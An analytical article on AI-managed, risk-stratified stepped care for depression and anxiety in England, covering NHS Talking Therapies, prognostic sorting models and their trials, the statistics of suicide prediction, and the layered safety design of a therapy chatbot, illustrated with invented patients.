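# AI-managed care for low-risk patients, with escalation to clinicians when they deteriorate

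## What risk-stratified stepped care is and where AI enters it

Risk-stratified stepped care is a way of rationing clinicians' time. The service predicts how much help each new patient will need. It gives most people a light treatment, tracks their progress, and moves them to something more intensive if they get worse or don't improve. In the AI-managed version, software delivers or monitors the light treatment for patients the service judges to be low-risk, and a clinician steps in when one of them deteriorates. Most experience with stepped care comes from treating depression and anxiety, and the largest example is a national service in England.

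Denise, an invented patient, is 41, works late shifts and has felt low for three months. She refers herself through an app and answers an online form about her symptoms. A clinician telephones later that week, agrees with her that depression is the main problem, and checks for immediate danger. A prediction model places her among the people likely to do well with little help, so she enters the low-risk tier, where an AI system delivers most of the care. For some weeks she works through exercises with a chatbot, often after midnight, and fills in two short questionnaires each week. Her depression score starts at 14 out of 27, falls to 11, then climbs to 20, a gradual deterioration that should trigger an alert. If she also types one night that her family would be better off without her, she may be in acute danger. A weekly questionnaire will not catch this in time, so the system has to detect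 it from the conversation.

A rule now determines whether Denise's case goes to a human, which is called escalation. The alert then has to reach someone who is on duty. Handover is complete only when a named clinician has accepted responsibility for her and acted, perhaps by ringing her, agreeing a safety plan and booking a course with a therapist. Denise tells the clinician that her partner controls her money and frightens the children, so the service now also has safeguarding duties, which are to protect children, and adults who cannot protect themselves, from abuse and neglect. The pathway can fail at any of these steps, and doing one well does not make up for failing at another. For example, a chatbot may treat mild depression well but still be a bad choice for Denise if nobody reads its alerts before Monday.

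### Starting low, or starting where the prediction points

Stepped care is much older than chatbots. In *Stepped care in psychological therapies*, Bower and Gilbody (2005) defined it as giving patients the least restrictive treatment that is still likely to bring a significant health gain, in a system that corrects itself because staff monitor results systematically and "step up" anyone whose current treatment is not achieving enough. In a publicly funded service, "least restrictive" mostly means using the fewest specialist hours. Bower and Gilbody proposed about four steps: self-help with no therapist input beyond the assessment, guided self-help or groups (one or two therapist hours per patient), brief individual therapy (about six hours), and longer individual therapy (about sixteen). An AI-managed tier belongs near the bottom in therapist hours, even if talking to it feels more like therapy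 than using a workbook does.

Stepped care depends mostly on its self-correction. Bower and Gilbody warned that without it, a focus on low-intensity treatment might be counterproductive. They also thought services should monitor patients' withdrawal as an outcome, whereas clinicians had tended to read it as weak motivation. Monitoring withdrawal matters more with software, because patients can leave by simply closing an app.

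In stratified care, the service predicts at entry how each patient will fare and assigns treatment intensity accordingly. Pure stepped care needs no prediction, but some patients must fail at a light treatment before they get the one they needed. Pure stratified care spares them this if the prediction is right, but has no remedy if it is wrong. A randomised trial has since compared the two approaches. The combined model uses a prediction at entry and monitoring afterwards. Bower and Gilbody had already allowed for such a model, since they would also reserve intensive treatment for people who can be "accurately predicted not to benefit" from something simpler.

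Matching patients to the right level of treatment accurately is hard. Thew, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Blending low- and high-intensity cognitive–behavioural therapy in NHS Talking Therapies*, identified six features associated with poorer recovery after low-intensity treatment alone, including a problem lasting more than two years, an earlier referral, a long-term physical illness, and complicating factors such as domestic abuse. Denise appeared to have none of these when she filled in the form, but she had one that she disclosed weeks later. Monitoring exists for patients like her, but it only helps if they can recover from starting with the wrong treatment. Bower and Gilbody therefore thought stepped care was most appropriate for disorders in which starting with too little treatment does no serious harm, and a better fit for bulimia than for anorexia.

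### How England's service does it

NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression began in 2008. In 2022–23 it saw 1.24 million people, and over 664,000 of them went on to a course of treatment. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018, last revised in March 2024) contains the service's rules. The service offers treatment at two steps, numbered 2 and 3.

At step 2, psychological wellbeing practitioners deliver low-intensity treatment: guided self-help based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), group courses, and digital programmes for some anxiety disorders. A course lasts roughly five to eight sessions. At step 3, high-intensity therapists deliver full CBT, counselling or one of several other therapies, for up to 12 to 20 sessions. People with more severe depression, post-traumatic stress disorder or social anxiety disorder should go straight to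 step 3, so the service already stratifies by diagnosis and severity. National guidance suggests a workforce of about 35% wellbeing practitioners and 65% high-intensity therapists. Software that took over all of step 2 would therefore replace the work of about a third of the clinical staff, but the service would still need all its high-intensity therapists to deliver the scarcer, longer treatments.

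At every session the patient completes the PHQ-9, a nine-question measure of depression scored from 0 to 27, and usually the GAD-7, a seven-question measure of anxiety scored from 0 to 21. The service treats a score of at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or 8 on the GAD-7 as a clinical case. Because small changes may be noise, it counts a change as reliable only if it is at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7. Denise's rise from 14 to 20 on the PHQ-9 just qualifies as reliable deterioration. "Reliable recovery" means starting as a clinical case, improving by a reliable amount, and finishing below the threshold on both measures. About half of treated patients recover, and two thirds show worthwhile improvement.

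Collecting questionnaire scores at every session also means that services have a recent score for patients who leave early. Services used to measure people only at the start and end of treatment, and lost many of the final scores. They probably overestimated their success, because the patients with missing scores had tended to do worse. With session-by-session scores, NHS England has outcome data for 98.5% of people who have a course of treatment. An AI service that reports results only for users who finished the programme would make the same mistake the earlier services did. The questionnaires also miss some patients, including a sizeable proportion of people disabled by social anxiety, who score below the GAD-7 threshold because they avoid the situations that frighten them.

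Two NHS England rules directly affect an AI-managed tier. The first is that every patient should have an assessment with a clinician. An online "front door" may collect information beforehand, but nobody should decide what the main problem is before that assessment. The second rule is harder to reconcile with such a tier, because it says clinicians should not sort patients into low, medium and high risk at all. NHS England's reason is that, among people in contact with mental health services who died by suicide, staff had rated four out of five as low risk at the most recent contact.

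A "low-risk tier" looks like what that rule forbids, and I think it is defensible only if "risk" means the risk that a light treatment will not be enough. Placing someone in the tier is then a judgement about how much treatment they need, not about whether they are safe. NHS England wants a safety plan for everyone, whatever their apparent level of risk, so Denise should have one even if she is in the low tier.

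### Reading the accuracy figures

The prediction at entry and the later alerts are both tests, and three measures describe how well a test works. In an invented example, a low-risk tier has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate, and a tool flags some of the 1,000.

| | Deteriorate | Do not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

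Sensitivity is the share of people with the problem whom the tool flags (40 out of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of people without the problem whom it does not flag (855 out of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the problem (40 out of 135, or about 30%). So the tool produces more than two false alarms for each true one, despite its respectable sensitivity and specificity. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the tool classifies 895 of 1,000 patients correctly, while one that never flagged anyone would classify 950 correctly.

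Positive predictive value depends on how common the problem is. If p is the share of patients who deteriorate, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

If only 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, the same tool flags 8 of them along with 99 who do not deteriorate, and its positive predictive value drops to about 7%. In the combined model, better sorting at entry makes deterioration rarer in the low tier, so clinicians must work through more false alarms to find each real case.

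Lowering the alert threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Bower and Gilbody described the decision to step up care as the same trade-off, between moving people needlessly and failing to move those who need it. They also worried that the staff time spent running such a system could cancel out its savings. At twenty minutes each, the 95 false alarms in the table would take nearly 32 hours of a clinician's time.

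The same scheme applies to the suicide figure. If four out of five people who died had a low rating, then a rating above "low" had a sensitivity of about 20%. That may slightly understate how well clinicians identified risk, since they may have prevented some deaths among the people they rated higher. Still, it is far too low to base decisions about care on.

### How much of the work the software does

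*A Framework for Automation in Psychotherapy* (Imel, Creed, Kious and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of automation that includes evaluation, documentation, training and assistance, whereas discussion of AI in therapy tends to go straight to replacing the therapist. The paper argues that judging a technology's limits requires being clear about what it automates. In the University of Utah's account of the work, co-author Vivek Srikumar, a computer scientist, compared the range to automation in cars: driver assistance has been around for years, full self-driving is at the extreme, and the risk may differ from level to level.

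For a pathway like Denise's, it helps to ask who composes the words the patient reads and what the clinician is doing meanwhile.

| Arrangement | Who composes the words | The clinician's part |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted system | People, in advance; software picks the next passage by rule | Writes or approves the script |
| AI assisting a clinician | The clinician, with drafts or summaries from the AI | Treats the patient |
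| AI treating under supervision | The AI, during the conversation | Holds responsibility, reviews progress, takes over when needed |
| AI treating alone | The AI, during the conversation | None, unless the patient seeks one out |

A scripted system is easy to check because a reviewer can read every possible output, but it responds poorly to anything its writers did not foresee. When the AI composes its own replies, nobody can read them all in advance, so safety depends much more on what happens after they are sent.

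The AI-managed tier is designed as AI treating under supervision, but in practice it can become AI treating alone without anyone deciding that it should. If the responsible clinician looks only at alerts, no human is monitoring the 865 unflagged patients in the earlier table, 10 of whom are getting worse. "A clinician supervises the service" could mean that someone reads a sample of conversations every day or that someone waits for an alarm.

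### Why services want it, and what they have bought

The UK government's 10 Year Health Plan for England (2025) says that AI-enabled care "could mean" "virtual therapists providing 24/7 support for mild or moderate need" in mental health, a softer commitment than some accounts suggest. This follows a passage on skin cancer care, in which healthcare assistants photograph suspicious lesions and AI helps to sort the pictures. Benign cases need no hospital appointment, and suspicious ones go to a specialist. The government wants similar approaches in other specialties, including mental health. The analogy is limited because a photograph of a mole needs to be assessed well once, whereas Denise's condition changes from week to week and someone has to keep checking it.

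Unmet need is the obvious argument for the proposal. According to NHS England's early 2026 announcement *NHS talking therapies completely changed my life*, over 670,000 people were treated in a year, about one in fourteen of the estimated 9.4 million adults with a common mental health condition. Waiting times explain only part of the gap. In a survey of over 2,000 adults published with those figures, 58% said they delay seeking help because their condition does not feel serious enough. A chatbot available at 1 a.m. might reach some of these people. I find this a better argument for it than the wait for a first appointment, since the service sees nine in ten people within six weeks of referral.

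The worse delays come when patients step up, which usually means a new therapist and often a second wait. In a study by Thew and colleagues, ten therapists trained in both low- and high-intensity treatment saw 43 patients, switching between the two as each patient needed. Treatment took 148 days on average, against 269 for matched patients who went through the two steps in sequence. The study was small and not randomised, and the difference in reliable recovery (54.1% against 44.7%) could be due to chance. But it suggests that much of the delay comes from the move between steps. An AI tier keeps that move and adds no therapists at the higher step. If the software escalates more people than wellbeing practitioners do now, the queue for step 3 will get longer.

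The lower step is short of staff, and many practitioners there leave for high-intensity training soon after qualifying. Besides using AI, the government could make better use of the counsellors and psychotherapists the country already has. Healthcare Today's *Commissioning private therapists could help tackle treatment backlog* (2026) reported an estimate that this could give more than 150,000 additional people a year access to therapy.

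All of this also depends on assumptions that Bower and Gilbody identified twenty years ago: that light treatment works as well as traditional therapy for at least some patients, that it saves resources, and that people will accept it. They were sceptical of the early evidence on computerised CBT. A review had reported that five of six trials found it as good as a therapist, but the trials had between 6 and 38 people per group. In four trials that found no significant difference, 9 of 32 comparisons still showed a medium or large one. In one study, a fifth of the patients offered computer-aided treatment refused it. People are more used to screens now, so that refusal rate may be out of date, but the concern about small trials still applies.

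Since the plan, the NHS's national AI rollout has so far focused on sorting patients rather than treating them. According to the July 2026 announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, an AI triage tool in the NHS App should reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and all users by April 2028. It directs people to a GP, a pharmacy, emergency care or self-care advice. Stan (2026), in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, reported that health leaders questioned the evidence even for triage. A local service could have commissioned a virtual therapist without a national announcement, since the UK government's *Impact statement 10 Year Health Plan* leaves many of the proposals to local design.

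Professional bodies have been wary from the start. The Royal College of Psychiatrists (RCPsych, 2025) wanted virtual care to complement in-person treatment, not replace it, and pointed to people with neurodevelopmental conditions and people without good digital access. Even the technology industry's trade body, techUK, whose members include virtual therapy providers, takes a similar position. Its submission, *Mental health strategy for England*, asked the government to invest in hybrids of digital and human care.

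Regulators are still working out how to judge such products. On 23 November 2026 the MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator, announced a testing programme to explore how to evaluate the safety of new digital mental health technologies (MHRA, *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026). It runs the programme with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes England's treatment guidelines. The programme will examine, among other questions, what evidence developers should have to produce (Business Quarter, *MHRA opens mental health AI testing programme*, 2026).

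## How patients are sorted into tiers

A service has to decide what patients are at risk of before it can sort them by risk. "Low risk" can mean that a patient's symptoms are mild today, that a light treatment will probably be enough, or that a dangerous event, such as a suicide attempt or an emergency admission, is unlikely in the coming weeks. A tool that assesses one of these tolerably well may be no use for assessing the others.

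A single scale from low to high cannot show both whether a patient may be at risk of suicide and how well they are likely to do in treatment. Ruth, an invented patient, is 58 and scores 12 on the PHQ-9, which only just makes her a clinical case. She has a steady job and gets on with people, so a prognostic model would predict that guided self-help will work for her. She also tried to kill herself eight years ago, has never told anyone, and has started thinking about suicide again. Owen, also invented, is 23, out of work, impulsive and wary of other people. He scores 11 and has no thoughts of suicide, but a model would predict that he will do badly in treatment. Ruth needs someone to ask about her safety, and Owen probably needs a therapist.

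Severity and complexity overlap only partly in real patients too. *Clinical judgement, case complexity and symptom scores as predictors of outcome in depression* compared patients' symptom scores with three measures of how complicated their cases were, and the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.41. Even at 0.41, the two measures share only about a sixth of their variation.

### Predicting who will recover

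The sorting algorithm tested most thoroughly in England's talking therapy services predicts recovery. To build it, Delgadillo, Huey and colleagues (2017, *Case complexity as a guide for psychological treatment selection*) took the records of 2,202 patients discharged from one service in northern England and kept the 1,512 with complete data. They split these at random, building the model on one half and reserving the other for testing.

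The model predicted which patients would finish treatment without remission. For depression, remission meant a reliable fall in the PHQ-9 score to below the clinical threshold. A second model did the same for anxiety, using the GAD-7. The candidate predictors were the two symptom scores, a score for how much the patient's problems interfered with work and daily life, answers to five yes-or-no questions about personality, age, gender, ethnicity and employment.

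To choose among these, Delgadillo and colleagues used a penalised regression called LASSO. Ordinary regression picks the weights that best fit the patients in the sample, including their quirks, so it often does worse on new patients. LASSO adds a penalty for large weights. It minimises

Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ|bⱼ|

where yᵢ is 1 if patient i did not reach remission and 0 if they did, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction, bⱼ is the weight on predictor j, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at zero this is ordinary regression. As λ rises, the weights shrink and the weakest reach exactly zero, which removes those predictors from the model. The researchers raised λ in small steps, estimated the error at each step on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, and kept the simplest model whose error was close to the lowest. The predictors that survived included the three scores, age, ethnicity, employment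 and four personality traits (avoiding people, suspicion, impulsiveness and dependence).

Each patient's weighted features add up to a prognostic index for depression and another for anxiety, and a higher index means a worse outlook. The researchers set a cut-off on each index that balanced sensitivity against specificity. They classed a patient as "complex" only if both indices were above their cut-offs, and everyone else as "standard". This rule reduced false alarms and kept the complex group to 28.6% of patients. However, someone with a very poor outlook for depression alone can still count as standard.

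On the half of the data saved for testing, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.64 for depression and 0.70 for anxiety. AUC is the probability that, given a random pair of patients, one who recovered and one who did not, the model ranks the one who did not recover as worse. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. At 0.64, the model puts 36% of such pairs in the wrong order. Canadian researchers using the same method reached an AUC of about 0.75 for both depression and anxiety in *Stratified Care in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* (2024).

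An AUC of 0.64 is modest, but the alternative is clinical judgement, and clinicians' choices bore little relation to patients' outlook. Clinicians agreed with the algorithm about where to start treatment in 65.6% of cases, barely more than expected by chance (κ = 0.09, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Patients with complex cases who went straight to high-intensity treatment were about 16 percentage points more likely to recover from depression than those who started with low-intensity treatment and moved up. These patients were not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in ways the records did not show.

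Using such a model to choose treatment has another problem. The researchers had scores only from the start and end of each patient's whole course, so the model could learn who does badly in the service overall but not who fails at the low-intensity step. Some of the patients it predicts will do badly may do so whatever the service gives them, and moving them up would gain nothing. To choose Owen's treatment, a service needs to know how much better he would do with a therapist than with guided self-help, and finding that out requires a trial.

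### The trial of stratified against stepped care

In *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression*, Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues (2021) tested the algorithm in four services in northern England. They randomised 30 clinicians rather than patients, because a clinician who used the algorithm for one patient might apply its logic to the next. All 30 were wellbeing practitioners who assessed new patients in telephone calls of about 40 minutes. Fifteen saw a treatment recommendation on screen during the call. The other fifteen entered the same data but saw no recommendation and followed the usual guidelines for stepped care.

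The software calculated each patient's probability of full remission from depression, anxiety, impairment and personality scores, employment status, and race and ethnicity, and classed the case as standard or complex. It recommended low-intensity treatment for standard cases, with the option of moving up later, and high-intensity treatment for complex ones. National guidelines overrode the prediction for some diagnoses. Patients with post-traumatic stress disorder, for example, went straight to high-intensity treatment regardless of their predicted chance of remission. The clinician discussed the recommendation with the patient before they chose a treatment, and their choice matched it in about 90% of cases.

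| | Stratified care | Stepped care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 583 | 368 |
| Started with low-intensity treatment | 50.9% | 78.5% |
| Had high-intensity treatment at some point | 56.9% | 29.1% |
| Remission of depression, all cases | 52.3% | 45.1% |
| Remission of depression, standard cases | 58.3% | 48.3% |
| Remission of depression, complex cases | 39.4% | 33.8% |
| Remission of anxiety | 49.4% | 46.2% |
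| Dropped out | 30.6% | 30.7% |

Stratified care produced better depression outcomes overall (p = 0.03), but the differences for anxiety and for complex cases could be due to chance. Stratified care cost about £105 more per patient. It would have a 50% chance of being cost-effective if a health service were willing to pay £1,320 for each additional patient who improves, and a 90% chance at £3,050.

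Unexpectedly, the clear gain was among standard cases, although the researchers had designed the algorithm to help complex ones. In the stratified group, 286 patients went straight to high-intensity treatment, but the algorithm had classed only 160 as complex. So at least 126 standard cases skipped the low-intensity step, either because of the guideline rules or because the clinician and patient chose to. Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledged that the benefit may have come from giving more people intensive treatment rather than from matching the right people to it. To separate these explanations, a trial would need a third group in which just as many patients went straight to high-intensity treatment without the algorithm choosing them.

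The trial has other weaknesses. Clinicians recruited their own patients after learning which group they were in. Patients in the stratified group were more depressed at the start, which the analysis adjusted for, and more often unemployed. All outcomes came from questionnaires that patients completed at their last session, which tended to be later in the stratified group. The trial did not follow patients beyond that session.

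The trial's results are encouraging for sorting patients by algorithm, but they are not evidence about AI treatment, because human practitioners delivered the low-intensity care in up to eight half-hour sessions. The services did not accept people with acute suicidal risk, psychosis or substance dependence, so the trial did not test whether the algorithm could identify patients in danger. The algorithm also sent far fewer people to low-intensity care than usual practice did, so sorting this way may not move large numbers of patients to software.

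### Predicting emergencies in older people

Services in physical medicine often predict the dangerous event itself. CareSage is a scoring system for older people who wear an emergency call button at home. Each day it estimates a person's chance of needing emergency transport to hospital in the next 30 days. It bases this on the person's age, gender and medical conditions, how long they have had the button, how often and how recently they have called for help, and what the calls were about. Its developers used data from more than 500,000 users, and its AUC is 0.78.

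*Predictive analytics and tailored interventions improve clinical outcomes in older adults* (Golas, Nikolova-Simons and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of CareSage among 370 home-care patients of Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. All the patients had a call button. In the intervention group, a nurse also monitored their CareSage scores and telephoned anyone the system flagged. She went through a questionnaire about their needs and arranged whatever seemed useful, from advice to a home visit. Unflagged patients continued their usual care.

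Over six months, the system flagged 39 of the 159 intervention patients included in the analysis. The nurse reached 34 of them and did 161 assessments, 18 of which led to further action. Visits to the emergency department, the main outcome, were 15% lower than in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Readmissions within 90 days of leaving hospital were much lower, at 7 against 24. Emergency call-outs were also lower, at 25 against 53, but I would not put much weight on that result. Four people in the control group accounted for 22 of the 53, and the analysis left out one person in the intervention group because they had used the button so much.

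The evidence for a cost saving is weaker than it looks. *A randomized trial examining the effect of predictive analytics and tailored interventions* (Nikolova-Simons, Golas and colleagues, 2021) reported from the same trial that yearly costs were 20% lower in the intervention group (p = 0.04). The researchers got this figure by fitting straight lines to each group's accumulating costs. Costs varied greatly between patients, and a plain comparison of the six-month averages ($7,182 against $9,002) gives a difference of about $1,800 with a standard error of about $2,000. Several researchers on both papers worked for Philips, a health technology company.

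CareSage also uses its score more safely than an AI-managed tier would. A flag adds a nurse's telephone call to the patient's existing care, so a false alarm wastes some of the nurse's time and a missed case leaves the patient no worse off. If the same score decided which patients could do without a nurse, a patient whose risk it missed would lose the nurse's care.

### Why suicide is so hard to predict

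Nearly a third of the control group in the CareSage trial visited an emergency department within six months. Suicide is far rarer, so even a fairly accurate algorithm can be wrong about most of the people it flags. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms' sensitivity was between 45% and 82%, and their specificity between 91% and 95%. At the rates of suicide and self-harm in those studies, only 6% to 17% of the people flagged went on to harm themselves or die by suicide.

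The positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), is the number of times a flag multiplies the odds of the event. Spittal and colleagues worked through a hypothetical algorithm with a ratio of 10, slightly better than the 6.5 to 9.9 they found. About 2% of people who leave hospital after treatment for self-harm die by suicide within a year. For someone in this group, a flag raises the odds from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of 17%. In the general population, where the yearly rate is about 0.01%, the same flag raises the probability to only 0.1%.

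Some studies report much better figures because of how the researchers chose their participants. In a Turkish study in the review, nearly half the participants had attempted suicide and the rest were healthy, and 83.5% of the algorithm's flags were correct. A Korean study used a sample of the general population aged 65 and over, with suicide as rare as it is in real life, and 0.7% of the flags were correct. The patients entering a service are much more like the Korean sample than the Turkish one.

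Spittal and colleagues concluded that these algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding whom to treat first, and that they do no better than the older risk questionnaires, which are themselves poor predictors. According to the University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict suicide risk*, most scales used after self-harm did no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings, and some did considerably worse.

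### Ten thousand applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a service and 200 of them will have a serious event, such as a suicide attempt, in the following year. The service uses a tool with 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and puts everyone the tool does not flag into the low-risk tier. These numbers are invented.

The tool flags 120 of the 200 people who will have an event. It also flags 1,960 (20%) of the other 9,800. Of the 2,080 people flagged, 5.8% have an event. The low-risk tier holds the remaining 7,920, of whom 80 (1.0%) have an event.

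The tool partly separates applicants by risk, since the event rate in the low-risk tier is half the 2.0% rate among all applicants. But 40% of the events still happen in that tier because so many people are in it. Group size also helps explain why most people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services had been rated low risk.

Moving the threshold does not solve the problem. The first row of this table repeats the example above, and the other two rows use a stricter and a looser threshold.

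| Sensitivity / specificity | People flagged | Flagged people who have an event | People in the low-risk tier | Events in the tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 80% | 2,080 | 5.8% | 7,920 | 80 |
| 45% / 95% | 580 | 15.5% | 9,420 | 110 |
| 90% / 45% | 5,570 | 3.2% | 4,430 | 20 |

With the strict threshold, more than half the events happen in the low-risk tier. The loose threshold leaves only 20 events there, but the service then has to find clinicians for 5,570 people, over half of all applicants, so the tier no longer saves much of the clinicians' time.

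### Whether a low-risk tier can survive the official advice

The rule against sorting patients into low, medium and high risk extends beyond NHS Talking Therapies. NICE's 2022 guideline on self-harm, NG225, advises clinicians not to use risk tools or overall risk categories to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who can be discharged. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) builds on this with guidance for all mental health practitioners in England, and calls static risk stratification "unacceptable". One reason it gives is that suicidal impulses can change within minutes, so a category from last week may already be wrong. It says services should remove risk categories from their record systems, and notes that coroners may raise failures to follow the guidance.

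NHS England wants practitioners to talk with patients instead of assigning them to a category. Together they work out what makes the patient more or less safe, decide whether anything needs to happen immediately, and write a safety plan. The plan covers warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and how to make the patient's surroundings safer.

In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel argued that NICE's review for NG225 included very little evidence and that its conclusions were too strong. That is a fair criticism of how NICE reached its advice, but a later and much larger review by Spittal and colleagues supports the same advice. The later review is not entirely independent of the English guidance, since two of its authors, Keith Hawton and Nav Kapur, also did research that NHS England relied on. However, the arithmetic of rare events is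 the same whoever does it, and only a much better tool would change the result.

Read literally, NG225 seems to rule out a low-risk tier, because the tier puts people in a category and uses that category to choose their treatment. The best defence is still that clinical need and prognosis, not danger, determine who is placed in the tier. About half of patients recover, so even a modestly accurate model can usefully change the estimate of a patient's odds of recovery. The service can also correct a wrong prediction by moving the patient to a higher tier, and everyone gets some treatment. Spittal and colleagues themselves want a needs assessment for every patient treated in hospital for self-harm, and people with different needs can reasonably get different amounts of therapy.

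This reply works only if every patient has an individual safety assessment with a practitioner, whichever tier the algorithm recommends. If Ruth tells the practitioner about her suicidal thoughts, the service should respond, which may well mean keeping her out of the AI tier. That would follow the guidance, which asks services to respond to what a patient needs now. If she doesn't mention the thoughts, the service should not take her silence as evidence that she is safe. Someone also has to read her answer to the ninth PHQ-9 question, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, because the algorithm treats a total score of 12 the same whether or not any of the points came from that question.

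A clinician who sees "low risk" in a patient's record may think it means a low risk of suicide. "Low-intensity tier" would be a safer label.

Even with a better label, patients in this tier will see fewer people. NHS England's first principle for keeping patients safe is a trusting relationship with a practitioner, and patients like Ruth may need time with someone before they disclose anything. If she passes the first assessment without mentioning her thoughts, she will spend the next few weeks talking mainly to software. So the tier is defensible only if the later checks for danger are good, however well patients are sorted at entry.

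### Errors at the gate

Some patients conceal what the service most needs to know. NHS England warns that people may deny suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear, including fear of being admitted to hospital. Denise, the patient from the opening example, did not mention her partner's behaviour on the intake form, perhaps because he could see her phone. Patients may also change their answers if they learn how their answers affect their tier. They might exaggerate their problems to get a human therapist, or play them down to be left alone.

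Missing information is another source of error. In the 2017 study, 31% of patients had incomplete records. When Delgadillo and colleagues filled the gaps statistically and rebuilt the model, its AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.63 for depression and from 0.74 to 0.66 for anxiety. A careless intake system may treat a blank answer as "no problem", which would make the patients with the most gaps look the healthiest. Sending anyone with important gaps to a clinician would be safer, but this could be a lot of people if nearly a third of records are incomplete. CareSage has a similar limitation, since the trial collected three months of call-button data before scoring began.

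A model may also be less accurate for some groups than for others, and an average figure will not show this. Only 45 of the 951 patients in the trial of stratified care were not white. If 20 of them had not recovered and the algorithm had flagged 12 of those 20, its sensitivity for the group would be 60%, but the 95% confidence interval would be about 36% to 81%, too wide to show whether the algorithm works for them. The services had also reduced ethnicity to "White British" or "other" before they passed the data to the researchers, so one figure would have covered very different groups. The CareSage trial took only English speakers, and 85% of its participants were white.

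Stratified care gives more treatment to patients with a poor outlook, so a model that uses ethnicity as a predictor and predicts worse recovery for a minority group will tend to send its members to therapists. This may help them. But the group's recovery may have been worse because the service treated them badly, for example by failing to provide interpreters. In that case, the model would wrongly attribute the effects of poor service to the patient's ethnicity.

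Bias can also enter through the outcome that a model predicts. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. It predicted patients' future costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores, and they had to be sicker to qualify. The CareSage trial did not predict cost, but it chose participants by how much their care had cost the year before. The CareSage score also depends on calls for help, so a frail person who never presses the help button may get a lower risk score than one who presses it often.

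Recovery is a better target than cost, but a model trained to predict it may be inaccurate for an AI-managed tier. The patients in the 2017 study had human practitioners, so the algorithm learned to predict who recovers with human help. Owen might do better with a chatbot than the model predicts, because he is wary of people, or he might stop using it after a week. The service can test the predictions only by measuring patients repeatedly after entry and checking whether those in the AI tier recover as often as predicted.

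## What the AI does for low-risk patients, and how well it works

In an ordinary service, a wellbeing practitioner would now guide Denise through a CBT workbook. In the AI-managed tier, software guides her instead. CBT suits this better than most therapies because much of it consists of exercises with written steps, in which the patient notices a thought, tests it against the evidence and tries doing something differently. Software can take people through those steps, but whether patients recover as often as they would with a practitioner is less clear, because most trials haven't compared the two.

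### One session, message by message

Limbic, a London company that sells AI tools to mental health services, has one of the better documented designs. It combines a general-purpose language model with what it calls a cognitive layer, a set of smaller models and rules that process each message before the language model receives it and check each reply before the patient sees it. *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that advises makers of medical software, describes the components. Denise's session below is invented but follows that design.

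Some information is available before the patient types anything. Limbic's app, Limbic Care, collects PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores and a measure of how much a patient's problems interfere with work and social life, according to its listing for public-sector buyers. Therapists can see what patients submit and assign them courses. Another part of the system tracks the patient's problems, which of them the conversations have covered, and what to discuss next.

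At half past midnight, Denise types that she is a useless mother because she forgot to sign her son's school form. The layer first screens the message for suicidal thoughts or danger to others, and would send her to a human if it found either. It also checks whether she has gone off topic or is trying to trick the software, and whether the message touches on any of 18 sensitive topics that need special handling, such as trauma, which the AI should not probe deeply.

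Another model looks for 16 thoughts, behaviours and emotional states that matter in CBT. Here it might pick out low mood and harsh self-criticism. A decision tree, which Limbic tuned by hand using a CBT manual, then selects the exercise. For Denise it might be a thought record, in which she writes down what happened, what she thought, the evidence for and against the thought, and a fairer version of it. The layer gathers the material for the exercise and builds a narrow prompt, which the language model turns into conversation. More models check the draft reply for harmful content and breaches of medical device rules, and check whether it continues the treatment.

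A decision tree chooses the exercise, and the language model writes the words. This makes the system easier to inspect, because a clinician can read the tree in advance.

The checks on the drafts are far from perfect. Innolitics gives the results as F1 scores, which combine positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity).

The check for harmful or non-compliant replies scored 0.73. If its sensitivity and PPV were equal, it would miss 27 of every 100 bad drafts, and 27 of every 100 drafts it flagged would be fine. The check on whether a reply continues the treatment scored only 0.59. False alarms do little harm because the system can write another draft, but bad drafts that the checks miss reach the patient.

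A clinician has already agreed with Denise what her main problem is, and the software should not revise that diagnosis, advise her about medication, judge her to be safe or discharge her. If she says she is sleeping three hours a night, the software can record this for the clinician.

### Scripts, instructions and layers

Developers could build Denise's session in two simpler ways. One is a scripted chatbot, but the script may not contain a suitable reply if she answers that her son will now miss the school trip.

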